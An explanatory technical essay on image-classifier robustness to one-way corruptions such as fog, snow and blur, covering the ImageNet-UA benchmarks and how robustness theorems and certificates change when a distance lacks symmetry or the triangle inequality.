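Suppose a network's accuracies against Snow are 80%, 70%, 60%, 30%, 20% and 10%, which add up to 270. The ATA values for Snow add up to 409.1, so the UAR is 66. The same accuracies against Fog would give a UAR of 60, because trained networks do better against Fog than against Snow. ImageNet-C also divides by a baseline, but it uses AlexNet, while UAR uses networks trained on the attack being tested. A UAR near 100 means the network does about as well as if it had been trained on the attack.

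The overall score, mUAR, is the average UAR across six attacks: L1, Elastic, JPEG, Fog, Snow and Gabor, which covers the image with a striped noise pattern. Researchers should not train on any of these six, but they may train on L∞ and L2.

### The 2019 results

The designers trained 48 networks on eight types of attack and tested them on ImageNet-100. These are some of the results for ResNet-50:

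| Training | Clean accuracy | UAR for L∞ | mUAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| L∞, ε = 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| L∞, ε = 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| L∞, ε = 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| L2, ε = 2,400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |
| L∞, ε = 16, and L2, ε = 4,800 | 68.4% | 81.5 | 50.9 |

Going from ε = 4 to ε = 16 in L∞ training raised the L∞ score by 17 points but lowered the average for unforeseen attacks by almost 5. Someone who tested only against L∞ would therefore have chosen the network that did worse on average against unforeseen attacks. The best L2 network reached 50.7, and training on both norms at once took twice as much computation for a gain of 0.2.

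L2 training substantially improved the UAR for every attack except Fog. Kireev and colleagues found a similar result for random fog. A likely reason is that fog lowers contrast across the whole image, which is very different from changing each pixel slightly.

Some methods that involve no attacks did help with Fog. In a separate comparison of networks trained on all of ImageNet, AugMix raised ResNet-50's UAR from 15.8 to 28.6 for Fog and from 11.9 to 24.7 for Snow. Patch Gaussian raised the Fog score to 23.9 but lowered the Snow score to 10.5.

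### The 2023 revision

The revised benchmark has nineteen attacks, eighteen of them newly designed by the group. The eight core attacks are JPEG, Elastic, Wood, Glitch, Kaleidoscope, Pixel, Snow and Gabor. Fog has moved from the core set to the eleven extra attacks, which researchers can use to tune a defence or test it more thoroughly, so a good score on the core set is not evidence of robustness to fog.

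The new score, UA2, is simpler than mUAR because it averages accuracy against the eight core attacks without dividing by ATA. A very hard attack therefore lowers a network's score, whereas UAR would have corrected for the difficulty. Each attack has a low, a medium and a high budget, and the main results use the medium one. For Snow on ImageNet, the budgets are 10, 15 and 25.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Snow | UA2 |
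|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard | 76.1% | 0.1% | 1.6% |
| ResNet-50, L∞ training at 8/255 | 54.5% | 15.6% | 10.0% |
| ResNet-50, L2 training at 5 | 56.1% | 15.4% | 13.9% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large | 87.3% | 4.0% | 19.2% |
| ConvNeXt-base, L∞ training at 4/255 | 76.1% | 30.2% | 22.3% |
| ViT-base, L∞ training at 4/255 | 76.8% | 27.1% | 25.8% |
| DINOv2 ViT-large | 86.1% | 14.2% | 27.7% |

DINOv2, which learned from a very large set of unlabeled images, has the highest UA2 but is only about half as accurate on Snow as the two larger L∞-trained networks. For readers who care mainly about snow, the Snow column is a better guide than the average.

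DINOv2's score of 14.2% may also be too high. Its accuracy under the benchmark's standard L∞ attack at 4/255 was 15.3%, but it fell to zero when Kaufmann and colleagues used AutoAttack, a stronger set of attacks. The robust ResNet-50 they compared it with lost only about five percentage points. They did not run an equally strong attack using Snow, so we don't know how much lower DINOv2's score would be under one.

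#### Can people still recognise the pictures?

The budget should leave the photograph's content intact, because otherwise a wrong answer would not show a weakness in the classifier. Kaufmann and colleagues checked this by asking people to label attacked images at the medium budget. For each image, four people either chose a label from a list or marked the image as too corrupted, and the majority answer counted.

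People labelled 95.4% of clean images correctly, 90.0% of images with Snow, and 91.2% on average across the eight attacks. They did worst on Glitch, at 80.2%, and marked 16.0% of the Glitch images as corrupted or ambiguous. The study did not include Fog.

People scored 90.0% and the best network in the table scored 30.2%, a gap much too large to blame on unreadable pictures. However, the study tested images that the attack had optimised against a network. A search for the snowfall that most confuses people might find much less legible pictures within the same budget.

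### How unusual is the worst snow?

Faint snow can be more harmful than heavy snow. In example images from 2019, the flakes became fainter as the attack optimised them, yet they caused confident errors that heavy random snow did not. These examples don't measure the effect over many images, but they show why a test should search the whole ball and not just its edge.

Random sampling finds few of these failures. Kaufmann and colleagues measured 74.1% accuracy under a random search that tried 1,000 settings for each image, compared with 7.2% under their attack.

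The two kinds of test can even rank training methods in opposite orders, as these scores for ResNet-50 show:

| Training | Accuracy at random settings | ImageNet-C mCE (lower is better) | UA2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 55.2% | 76.7% | 1.6% |
| AugMix | 59.1% | 65.7% | 3.5% |
| L2, ε = 5 | 43.2% | 89.0% | 13.9% |
| L∞, ε = 8/255 | 40.6% | 85.1% | 10.0% |

L2 and L∞ training made the network perform worse on average-case corruptions but better on worst-case ones. Which result matters more depends on whether we expect an adversary to choose the snow or fog.

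A failure found by an attacker may still matter for safety if many similar snowfalls also cause it. Rossolini (2026), in *How Worst-Case Are Adversarial Attacks?*, measures this for ordinary pixel noise. The method takes the direction v of a successful attack, draws random noise around κv, and rescales the noise to the attack's size. At κ = 0 the noise is equally likely to point in any direction, and as κ grows it concentrates around the attack. The share of these noisy images that the network mislabels estimates how typical the failure is.

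Rossolini suggests κ = D^¼ as a reference value, where D is the number of values in the image. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, this is about 20, while the random part of the noise has a typical length of about 388, so the push towards the attack is slight. On ResNet-50 with an L∞ budget of 8/255, a 20-step attack succeeded on every image, but at the reference value only 3.1% of the noisy images fooled the network. A simple one-step attack succeeded on 90.9% of images, but the noise around it fooled the network 14.4% of the time, so the stronger attack had found failures that noise was less likely to reproduce.

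Rossolini did not test snow or fog, but the method would carry over quite naturally to ImageNet-UA. The settings δ already have a norm, so we could draw random snowfalls around the harmful one and count the errors. It would not matter that snow cannot be undone, because we would sample only the settings.

### Robustness that carries over in one direction

Training against one attack may help with a second even if training against the second does not help with the first. This asymmetry is separate from the one-way nature of snow and also occurs between two pixel norms, L1 and L∞. In the 2019 experiments, stronger L1 training raised the UAR for L1 from 70 to 87 and the UAR for L∞ from 50 to 59. According to the summary on OpenAI's website, L∞ training at first improved robustness to L1 but reduced it as the training became stronger.

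Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed recent figures in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*. They trained CIFAR-10 networks against one attack at a time and tested each network against twelve, including ImageNet-UA's core set at the medium budgets. StAdv in this table is a warping attack similar to Elastic, and Wood overlays a pattern of rings.

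| Attacks A and B | Trained on A, tested on B | Trained on B, tested on A |
|---|---|---|
| L∞ and Snow | 36.8% | 0.0% |
| StAdv and Snow | 57.8% | 0.0% |
| Elastic and Snow | 53.7% | 15.2% |
| Elastic and Wood | 72.9% | 33.7% |

Part of the difference is because some attacks are harder than others. The network trained on Snow was 92.0% accurate against Snow, while the one trained on L∞ was only 51.0% accurate against L∞. But the asymmetry remains if we divide by these figures, as UAR does. Training on Elastic gives 58% of the accuracy against Snow that training on Snow would give, while training on Snow gives 19% of the accuracy against Elastic that training on Elastic would give.

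It is less clear that L∞ training helps much with Snow, because the comparison includes no undefended network and training on Kaleidoscope's coloured polygons gave slightly higher accuracy in Snow (40.9%) than L∞ training did (36.8%). Training on the two warping attacks gave the most protection. The result in the other direction is much easier to interpret, since a network trained on Snow had 0% accuracy against L∞ attacks.

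#### When does robustness carry over?

In the simplest case, one perturbation set contains the other. A classifier that withstands every fog up to density 2 also withstands every fog up to density 1, but one that withstands every fog up to density 1 may not withstand density 2. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, study this harder direction, in which a classifier is trained against a set S and tested against a larger set T that contains S.

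They split the classifier into a feature extractor h and a final step that turns features into a label. The variation of h over a perturbation set N is

V(h, N) = average over images x of [ max over x₁, x₂ in N(x) of ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖₂ ].

This is the same kind of measure as the largest gap between embeddings that Liu and colleagues use. Suppose the final step and the loss (the penalty for a wrong answer) together magnify differences between features by at most a factor K. Then, on average, the worst loss over T exceeds the worst loss over S by at most K·V(h, T). This is because the features of the highest-loss image in T(x) differ from those of x by no more than the maximum in the formula, so its loss exceeds the loss at x by at most K times that maximum. The worst loss over S(x) is at least the loss at x, because x belongs to S(x).

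During training, however, only V(h, S) is known. An expansion function s connects the two by guaranteeing

V(h, T) ≤ s(V(h, S))

for every feature extractor h that the network could learn. It must increase steadily from s(0) = 0, with no jump at zero, and never be smaller than its input. If such a function exists, making the features steadier over S also limits how much they can vary over T.

Sometimes no expansion function exists. If S(x) contains only x, then V(h, S) is zero for every h, however much h varies over other images. The same can happen with fog. Let S be white fog and let h be the ratio between two pixels' gaps from white, which fog leaves unchanged if the pixels are at equal depth. Then V(h, S) is zero. Darkening the second pixel of the picture (0.2, 0.6) to 0.5 changes h from 2 to 1.6. If T also allows this small change, V(h, T) is positive, so no expansion function can bound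 it in terms of V(h, S). Perfect robustness to fog therefore does not guarantee any robustness to pixel noise.

The opposite direction is more favourable, at least for linear features, h(x) = Wx + b. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal prove that a linear expansion function exists from one Lp ball to its union with another, as long as W does not stretch some directions vastly more than others. A similar argument works from an L2 ball to fog. Let σ be the largest factor by which W stretches any direction. Ignoring the limits on pixel values, the variation over an L2 ball of radius 0.5 is exactly σ, because the ball is 1 across. Severity 5 fog on CIFAR-10-C moves an image by 10.2 on average. Let T be the ball plus the foggy image. The greatest distance between two points in T then averages 10.7, so the variation over T is on average at most 10.7 times the variation over the ball.

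For linear features, robustness to pixel noise implies some robustness to fog, but robustness to fog implies none to pixel noise. A factor of 10.7 is a weak guarantee, which may partly explain why L2 training improved robustness to Fog so little in 2019.

It is not known whether real neural networks have expansion functions. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal measured variation at 315 points during the training of 15 networks and found that a straight line with a fairly small slope bounded all the results. But they tested only L2 and L∞ balls, and the bound may not hold for other networks that training could produce.

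#### Training for attacks that have not appeared yet

The theory suggests adding a penalty for variation during training. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal did this with a ResNet-18 trained on L2 attacks. With the penalty, its accuracy rose from 0.8% to 34.4% when an attacker could choose between L2 and StAdv, while its accuracy on clean images fell from 88.5% to 85.2%.

The gains against snow are smaller. In the 2025 experiments on CIFAR-10, the variation penalty raised accuracy against Snow from 24.6% to 29.1% for a network trained on L2 attacks, and from 36.8% to 39.2% for one trained on L∞ attacks. For many other choices of initial training attack, penalties of this kind lowered accuracy against Snow.

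Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues also prove a bound that does not require one perturbation set to contain the other. For a given network, it limits the difference in loss between two attacks by adding how far each can move the network's output from its output on the clean image. The sum is the same in either order, so we cannot predict from the bound alone which way robustness will carry over. Training a network on Snow probably makes the distance for Snow small, but the distance for L∞ may still be large.

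They propose updating a network whenever a new attack appears, with a penalty on these distances. When a network trained on L2 was then trained on StAdv, its accuracy against L2 fell from 69.7% to 45.5% without the penalty and from 69.8% to 62.2% with it. In a test on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, they trained a network on L2 and then updated it with both L2 and Snow. Adding the penalty to the update raised the network's accuracy against the worse of the two attacks on each image by 7.85 percentage points.

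Networks are still far from robust to all the attacks at once. In the main comparison of networks trained on a single attack, the best average accuracy over the twelve attacks was 52.1%. When the attacker could choose the most harmful of the twelve for each image, none of these networks exceeded 8.4%.

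## Which results about robustness need symmetry or the triangle inequality?

We need theorems to rule out failures, because tests can only find them, but many theorems about robustness assume that the distance is a metric. To learn which ones hold for one-way corruptions, we have to check where each proof uses symmetry or the triangle inequality. Some proofs use neither, some need a small change, and one well-known theorem becomes false.

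### From a detector to a classifier

A detector is a classifier that can also reject an image instead of labelling it. Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that for any metric, detection is hardly easier than classification, even though a detector only has to notice that something is wrong with an image, not work out what the original showed.

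A detector is robust at ε on a clean image x if it labels x correctly and, for every image within ε of x, either gives the right label or rejects. From such a detector, Tramèr builds an ordinary classifier that is robust at ε/2. Given an image z, which an attacker may have changed, the classifier works as follows:

1. If the detector accepts z, output the detector's label.
2. If the detector rejects z, search the images within ε/2 of z for any image that the detector accepts, and output its label.
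3. If there is no such image, guess.

Suppose z lies within ε/2 of x. If the detector accepts z, the label is right, because z is also within ε of x. If the detector rejects z, the search must find something, because x lies within ε/2 of z and the detector accepts x. The search may find some other image w first, but then

d(x, w) ≤ d(x, z) + d(z, w) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε,

so the detector's label for w is right too.

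The last step uses the triangle inequality. An earlier step uses symmetry, which is easier to miss. The attack limits the distance from x to z, but the search needs the distance from z to x.

For a neural network, the search in step 2 is an intractable optimisation problem, so the classifier is of little practical use. Tramèr uses the theorem to check published claims. Of 14 detectors, 12 had results that implied a classifier far more robust than any known at the time. One CIFAR-10 detector had a claimed robust accuracy of 75% at an L2 distance of 2.9. That implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at 1.45, where the best known classifier had 30%. Most of the 14 had been tested only against fixed attacks, not attacks designed to evade them.

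### The same proof in fog

White fog of s = 0.3 turns the clean picture x = (0.2, 0.6) into z = (0.407, 0.704). Suppose the budget is ε = 1, and the detector labels x correctly and rejects every foggy version of it. The detector is then robust on x, as it would be at any other budget.

A forward search covers the images that fog of up to 0.5 can make from z, which run from z to (0.641, 0.820). The detector rejects all of them because they are foggy versions of x. The search does not include x, so the classifier has to guess.

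A backward search covers the images that fog of up to 0.5 could have turned into z. It reaches x after removing 0.3 of fog, but continues to (0.023, 0.511), a clearer picture than x. The detector's robustness on x applies only to x and foggier versions of it, so the detector may accept this clearer picture and mislabel it. Tramèr's construction takes any image the detector accepts, so it may take this one.

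The proof therefore fails for fog, but its conclusion may still be true, and it is true for idealised fog of known colour and depth. The classifier can remove the fog a little at a time and stop at the first picture the detector accepts. This search stops at x or earlier, because the detector accepts x. Every picture it passes before x is x with some fog added, so the detector either rejects that picture or labels it correctly. This works for any amount of fog up to ε, so the classifier is robust up to ε, not just ε/2. The search takes little computation because it varies only one number.

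Without symmetry, the conclusion of Tramèr's theorem can be false even when the triangle inequality holds, if the corruption destroys information. One such corruption brightens both pixels of a picture by t and lowers any value above 1 to 1. Brightening by 0.1 and then by 0.2 is the same as brightening by 0.3, so the directed distance obeys the triangle inequality. The two arrow pictures used earlier are a = (0.7, 0.9) for "left" and b = (0.9, 0.7) for "right". A detector that labels these two correctly and rejects everything else is robust at every budget, because brightening never turns one into the other. But at t = 0.3 both become (1, 1), so, as with snow, no classifier can have a robust risk below 50% when a and b are equally common.

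### A version that needs neither axiom

We can repair the theorem by assuming a stronger detector, one that is robust over U⁻¹(U)(x), the set of images that share a corrupted version with x. Such a detector labels x correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every other image in the set. Given a corrupted image z from U(x), a classifier can search all of U⁻¹(z), the set of images that can turn into z, and output the label of any image the detector accepts. The search finds at least x. Any other image it finds shares the corrupted version z with x, so the detector labels it correctly. The resulting classifier is therefore robust over U.

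The only assumption in this argument is that "no change" is an allowed change. If the distance is a metric, U⁻¹(U) for a budget of ε/2 lies inside the ball of radius ε, so the argument recovers Tramèr's theorem. In the brightening example, a and b share the picture (1, 1), so the detector would have to label b "right" when b is the clean picture and label it "left" or reject it when a is the clean picture, which is impossible.

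The repaired version also covers adversarial patches, small areas that an attacker can repaint at will. Tramèr mentions patches as an open case because their size is usually measured by the number of adjoining pixels changed, which violates the triangle inequality. Two patches of 5 by 5 pixels in opposite corners of a CIFAR-10 image cover 50 pixels, but a single rectangular patch that contains both covers all 1,024. Patches are symmetric, though, since a second patch in the same place can restore the original. Two images share a patched version exactly when they differ by at most two patches, so a detector robust to any two patches gives a classifier robust to any one patch.

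### Codes for one-way errors

Tramèr compares the theorem to a standard result about error-correcting codes, which add extra bits to a message so that the receiver can detect and correct errors. A code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many. To correct errors, the receiver looks for the valid codeword nearest to the damaged message, just as the classifier looks for an accepted image near z.

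That result assumes that errors go both ways, from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 0. If errors can only turn a 1 into a 0, detecting them takes far fewer extra bits than correcting them. A Berger code appends the number of zeros in the message, written in binary. Errors in the message can only raise the true number of zeros, and errors in the appended count can only lower the number written there. After any error the two numbers differ, so the code detects every combination of one-way errors. A message of 1,000 bits needs 10 extra bits.

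But the same code may not be able to correct even one error. The messages 10 and 01 each contain one zero, so their codewords are 1001 and 0101. If each loses its first 1, both become 0001, and the receiver can tell that an error has occurred but not which message was sent. Similarly, the two arrow pictures can't be told apart once both have brightened to white.

### From a classifier to a detector

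Tramèr also proves the converse: a classifier robust at ε/2 gives a detector robust at ε. The detector rejects z if the classifier gives any image within ε/2 of z a different label from z, and otherwise outputs the label of z. Suppose an attacker moves x a distance of up to ε to z, and the detector accepts z. Some image m lies halfway, within ε/2 of both. The classifier gives m the same label as z, because the detector accepted z, and the correct label for x, because the classifier is robust within ε/2 of x. The label of z is therefore correct.

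Tramèr states the theorem for "an arbitrary metric", but it can fail in metric spaces that lack halfway points. If a space contains only two images, which have different labels and are at distance 2 from each other, a correct classifier is automatically robust at distance 1. No detector can be robust at distance 2, because it would have to accept each image as clean and also reject it as an attack on the other. This problem does not arise for Lp distances, because the average of two images is a halfway point.

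Applying half the fog gives a halfway image, so idealised fog has halfway images too, but the detector has to check backward to use them. Take a classifier that labels an image "pedestrian" when the first pixel is below 0.6 and "empty road" otherwise. On x = (0.2, 0.6) it is robust to fog of 0.5, which raises the first pixel to 0.515. Fog of 1 raises it to 0.706 and changes the label to "empty road". A forward check would again accept the wrong label, but a backward check over 0.5 reaches the halfway image, finds the label "pedestrian", and rejects.

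The backward check can also reject clean pictures. Let (0.65, 0.8) be a clean picture of an empty road. The classifier labels it correctly and keeps that label however much fog we add. But removing fog of 0.5 gives (0.423, 0.670), which the classifier labels "pedestrian", so the detector rejects the clean picture, which counts as an error. With a metric, this cannot happen to an image on which the classifier is robust, because the check covers the same ball on which the label is constant. With fog, the detector keeps its accuracy on clean pictures only if the classifier's label is also constant on their backward balls.

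### Learning from a batch of test images

Some theorems concern how much data a learner needs to become robust. In the transductive setting, the learner receives n labelled training images and the n unlabelled test images it must label, which an attacker may already have corrupted. Montasser and colleagues prove a bound for this setting that holds for any perturbation set U, so it needs neither symmetry nor the triangle inequality.

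Their learner chooses from a class H of two-label classifiers. It looks for a classifier h that meets two conditions:

- for every training image z, h gives the correct label to all of U⁻¹(z)
- for every test image z, h gives a single label to z and all of U⁻¹(z)

Let v be the VC dimension of H, which is the largest number of images that classifiers in H can label in every possible combination. If some classifier in H makes no errors over U⁻¹(U), then with probability at least 1 − δ the share of test images that h mislabels is at most

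(v·log₂(2n) + log₂(1/δ)) / n.

With v = 10, n = 10,000 and δ = 1%, this is 1.5%.

The proof does not require that a corrupted image z can be turned back into its original x. It first replaces the corrupted test images with their unseen originals. Since x is in U⁻¹(z), h gives x and z the same label, so it makes as many mistakes on the originals as on the corrupted images. The rest is a standard argument about uncorrupted data. It pools all 2n originals and splits them at random into training and test halves. If a given labelling has k mistakes, the chance that all k fall in the test half is at most 2⁻ᵏ. H can produce at most about (2n)ᵛ labellings of the pool, so the chance that this happens for any labelling with k mistakes is at most (2n)ᵛ·2⁻ᵏ. Setting this equal to δ and solving for k gives the bound.

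The bound still holds if an attacker has also corrupted the training images, as long as their labels are correct. This is useful for weather corruptions because training photographs may already be hazy.

If no classifier in H is perfect over U⁻¹(U), the learner picks the one that comes closest to meeting both conditions. Its error is then at most

2·OPT + O(√((v + log(1/δ)) / n)),

where OPT is the lowest robust risk over U⁻¹(U) that any classifier in H achieves.

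The condition on U⁻¹(U) is the hard one to meet. It doubles the radius for an Lp ball, and no classifier can satisfy it in the brightening example. In the ordinary setting, where the learner never sees the test images in advance, the known bound requires robustness only over U, but roughly 2ᵛ replaces v in the formula. With the same numbers as above and ignoring constants, that bound exceeds 100%, so it guarantees nothing.

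### Adding rejection, and taking the cube root of a set

Palumbo and colleagues let the transductive learner reject images as well. Their theorem for this setting requires symmetry (U = U⁻¹) and a cube root of U, which is a smaller perturbation set, written U^(1/3), that gives exactly U when applied three times. For an Lp ball of radius ε, the cube root is the ball of radius ε/3.

Their error bound has the same form as the first one above, but it requires a classifier that makes no errors over U^(2/3), a ball of radius 2ε/3, while Montasser and colleagues require one for radius 2ε. If the classes are far enough apart for a classifier to be robust at radius 2ε, transduction alone handles attacks up to ε, and adding rejection raises this to 3ε. However, the learner may not find any classifier that meets its conditions, even when the assumptions hold.

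The proof divides the path from an original x to its attacked version z into three equal steps, through z₁ and z₂:

- The classifier h has one label within ε/3 of z₁, which covers both x and z₂.
- The detector accepts z only if h has one label within ε/3 of z, which also covers z₂.
- So if the detector accepts z, then z, z₂, z₁ and x all have the same label.

With fog, the first step fails because the learner requires one label over U⁻¹ of z₁, which contains clearer versions of z₁, but z₂ is foggier. For example, suppose the "pedestrian" classifier has its threshold at 0.6 and a total fog of 1.5 is added in three equal increments. The first pixel then goes from 0.2 to 0.515 at z₁, 0.706 at z₂ and 0.821 at z. The label is "pedestrian" at z₁ and at everything clearer, as the learner requires. From z₂ to z it is "empty road", so the detector accepts z with the wrong label.

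In the paper's appendix, Palumbo and colleagues state a more general theorem for any U. The proof moves from z₁ to z₂, but h is known to be constant only over U⁻¹(z₁), so this step needs symmetry, which the theorem does not assume. The fog example is a counterexample to the general theorem. The main theorem is unaffected because it assumes U = U⁻¹.

Because the learner does not know where z₁ is, Palumbo and colleagues in practice require the classifier to give the same label everywhere z₁ could be. For idealised fog, the backward version of this requirement covers all of U⁻¹(z), including x. A classifier that meets it satisfies the bound of Montasser and colleagues without symmetry or roots. But this brings us back to the learner of Montasser and colleagues, and only their stronger condition over U⁻¹(U) guarantees that such a classifier exists.

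Cube roots are a separate difficulty. Idealised fog has one if we can divide its density by three. In the benchmark's units, with a fixed pattern and a maximum pixel value of 1, the cube root of a budget of c = 3 is c = 0.59 rather than 1, because (1 + 0.59)³ ≈ 1 + 3. A minimum density can remove the root. If the densest permitted fog is less than three times as dense as the thinnest, any fog in the root gives a forbidden density when applied three times. Benchmark snow has no obvious root either, since three snowfalls generally leave streaks in three directions.

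For pixel norms, combining transduction and rejection helps in experiments. On CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 8/255, Palumbo and colleagues report a robust accuracy of 73.9% with both, 63.4% with rejection only, and 54.1% for the best method with transduction only. The 73.9% figure also passes Tramèr's check, because it is below the 79% that the best ordinary classifier achieved at half the budget.

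### Nearest-prototype certificates

A nearest-prototype classifier stores a few example images, called prototypes, and gives each new image the label of the closest one. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers*, prove a certificate for it that takes one subtraction. Let D be the distance from a correctly labelled image z to the nearest prototype with the right label, and D′ the distance to the nearest one with a wrong label. The label cannot change within a radius of

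(D′ − D) / 2.

If D = 1 and D′ = 3, the certified radius is 1. Suppose an attacker moves z to x, at distance r. The right prototype w gets at most r further away, and a wrong prototype w′ gets at most r closer:

- d(x, w) ≤ d(x, z) + d(z, w)
- d(z, w′) ≤ d(z, x) + d(x, w′)

The gap between them shrinks by at most 2r, so the label holds as long as 2r is less than D′ − D.

Voráček and Hein write that the triangle inequality is the only technical requirement, but their definition of a distance also includes symmetry, and the proof uses it. The first line of the proof contains d(x, z), and the second contains d(z, x). The attacker moved from z to x, so d(x, z) is the distance back, which is infinite for fog. Measuring from prototype to image instead of from image to prototype doesn't help, because d(x, z) then appears in the second line.

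A certificate with a smaller radius still holds if the return distance is longer than the outward distance but at most k times as long. The gap then shrinks by at most (1 + k)r, so the certified radius becomes (D′ − D)/(1 + k). For k = 1 this is the original formula, and for k = 3 the radius is half as large. The radius approaches zero as k grows.

A prototype classifier that used the fog distance would be nearly useless, because almost every new photograph would be infinitely far from every prototype. Voráček and Hein instead use LPIPS, a learned similarity measure that is symmetric. On CIFAR-10, their certified accuracy under LPIPS is higher than the accuracy Laidlaw and colleagues measured for an adversarially trained network under actual attacks.

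### What a weaker triangle inequality costs

*Center Smoothing* applies to networks whose outputs are images, boxes or sets. It makes many copies of the input, adds random noise to each, runs the network on them, and returns the centre of the smallest ball that contains at least half of the outputs.

Suppose an attacker changes the input from x to x′, and let p and q be the centres that the method returns for them. Suppose also that a ball of radius R around p still contains more than half of the noisy outputs for x′. The smallest ball around q contains at least half of the same outputs, and its radius is at most R. The two balls together hold more than all of the outputs, so they must share some output y. The triangle inequality then gives

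d(p, q) ≤ d(p, y) + d(y, q) ≤ 2R.

Some distances satisfy the triangle inequality only up to a factor γ, so that d(a, c) ≤ γ·(d(a, b) + d(b, c)). The bound then becomes 2γR. Squared L2 distance has γ = 2. The practical algorithm estimates the centre from samples, which raises the ordinary bound from 2R to 3R. Deriving that bound uses the inequality twice, so with γ = 2 it becomes 10R. For squared L2 distance, taking the square root first gives a slightly better bound of 9R, because L2 distance satisfies the ordinary inequality and its bound is 3√R.

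The benchmark's fog strength c also satisfies a relaxed triangle inequality if we fix the pattern, keep m = 1 and cap the strength of each step. For example, if neither of two fogs exceeds c = 3, their combined strength, c₁ + c₂ + c₁c₂, is at most 2.5(c₁ + c₂), so the inequality holds with γ = 2.5. No γ is large enough if there is no cap, or if random patterns make the direct distance infinite.

Symmetry is harder to do without. Both balls contain y, so we know the distances from p to y and from q to y, but the proof needs the distance from y to q. If the distance between outputs were one-way, the same argument would show only that p and q can both turn into y, so q would lie in U⁻¹(U)(p) for a budget of R. For saturating snow, that set can include a picture of something else. All this concerns the distance between outputs. For inputs, the method assumes an attacker limited by L2 distance,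 and smoothing against corruptions such as blur needs a different kind of noise.

The table lists each result with the properties its proof uses and the part that remains for a one-way corruption.

| Result | Properties used | What remains for a one-way corruption |
|---|---|---|
| Detector to classifier (Tramèr) | Symmetry, triangle inequality | A detector robust over U⁻¹(U) gives a classifier robust over U. For idealised fog, an ordered backward search keeps the full budget. |
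| Classifier to detector (Tramèr) | Symmetry, halfway images | It works with a backward check if halfway images exist and the label is also constant on the backward balls of clean images. |
| Transductive bound (Montasser and colleagues) | Neither axiom | The whole bound |
| Transduction with rejection (Palumbo and colleagues) | Symmetry, a cube root of U | The transductive bound, under its stronger condition |
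| Nearest-prototype certificate (Voráček and Hein) | Symmetry, triangle inequality | A radius of (D′ − D)/(1 + k) if returning costs at most k times as much, and nothing if return is impossible |
| Stable outputs (*Center Smoothing*) | Symmetry, triangle inequality up to a factor γ | If the output distance is one-way, only that the two outputs can turn into a common third |

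## Can robustness to a one-way corruption be certified?

The nearest-prototype proof fails for fog because it uses the distance from the corrupted image back to the original. A certificate can avoid that distance by working with the corruption's settings. For Gaussian blur, this gives guarantees both from a sharp image to its blurred versions and from a blurred image to its possible originals, but the first covers a much wider range.

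### Random blur instead of random noise

Randomized smoothing gives an existing classifier a provable radius of robustness. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy, and returns the most common label. A small change to the image only slightly changes the distribution of noisy copies, so a label with a large majority keeps its majority. If the noise in each pixel is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and the winning label has probability p, the label does not change within an L2 distance of σΦ⁻¹(p) from the image, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For p = 0.95 this distance is 1.64σ.

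Pixel noise is of little use for certifying robustness to fog. Severity 5 fog moves a CIFAR-10 image by 10.2 on average, so with p = 0.95 the noise would need a standard deviation of about 6.2, on pixels that range only from 0 to 1. TSS (Transformation-Specific Smoothing), the method of Li and colleagues, replaces the noise with random amounts of the corruption. To certify a classifier against blur, it blurs each copy of the image by a random amount and counts the labels the classifier assigns.

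The proof has to account for the effect of applying random blur to an image that is already blurred, so Li and colleagues need the "resolvable" transformations described earlier, which are closed under composition. Their full definition also requires that, for a fixed first setting α, different values of the second setting β give different values of the combined setting γ, and that γ changes smoothly with β at a rate that is never zero. They call the transformation additive if γ = α + β.

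Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it, with weights that follow a bell curve. Li and colleagues measure the amount of blur by α, the square of the curve's radius in pixels. They prove that for non-negative α and β, blurring by α and then by β is the same as blurring once by α + β. For example, blurring with a radius of 3 pixels and then 4 is the same as blurring once with a radius of 5, because 9 + 16 = 25. The directed distance for blur therefore obeys the triangle inequality exactly, as it does for idealised fog.

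Blur can't be negative, so the random amounts must all be positive, which rules out ordinary Gaussian noise. Exponential noise is a natural choice. With rate λ, it has mean 1/λ and exceeds α with probability e^(−λα). It is also memoryless, meaning that among the draws that exceed α, the excess over α has the same distribution as the original noise. Blurring an image by α and then by a random exponential amount therefore gives the same mixture of images as blurring it only by a random exponential amount and keeping the draws above α.

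### One classifier, two radii

Suppose the winning label gets a share p of the votes for a sharp image x, and we then blur x by α. The votes for the blurred image are the votes for x in which the random blur exceeded α, which make up a share e^(−λα) of the total. At most 1 − p of the votes for x went to other labels, and in the worst case all of these are among the ones we keep. The other labels then have a share of (1 − p)·e^(λα), so the winning label keeps its majority if

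α < (1/λ)·log(1/(2(1 − p))).

For p = 0.95 and λ = 1, this forward radius is log 10 ≈ 2.30. Li and colleagues give the condition as α < −log(1 − p_A + p_B)/λ, where p_A is a lower bound on the winning class's probability and p_B is an upper bound on the runner-up's. Setting p_B = 1 − p_A gives the formula above.

At deployment we have only a blurred image z, and want to know whether its unseen original x has the same label. The following derivation uses the same setup, but it is not a result that Li and colleagues state. Let p now be the winning label's share of the votes for z, and let α be the blur that turned x into z. The votes for z again make up a share e^(−λα) of the votes for x. The remaining votes for x come from images sharper than z, about which z tells us nothing, so they could all go to another label. The winning label is certain only of a share p·e^(−λα), which is a majority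 if

α < (1/λ)·log(2p).

For p = 0.95 and λ = 1, this backward radius is log 1.9 = 0.64, just over a quarter of the forward radius. As p approaches 1, the forward radius grows without limit, but the backward radius never exceeds 0.69/λ, the median of the noise. If the original blur was larger than the median, more than half the votes for x come from images sharper than z.

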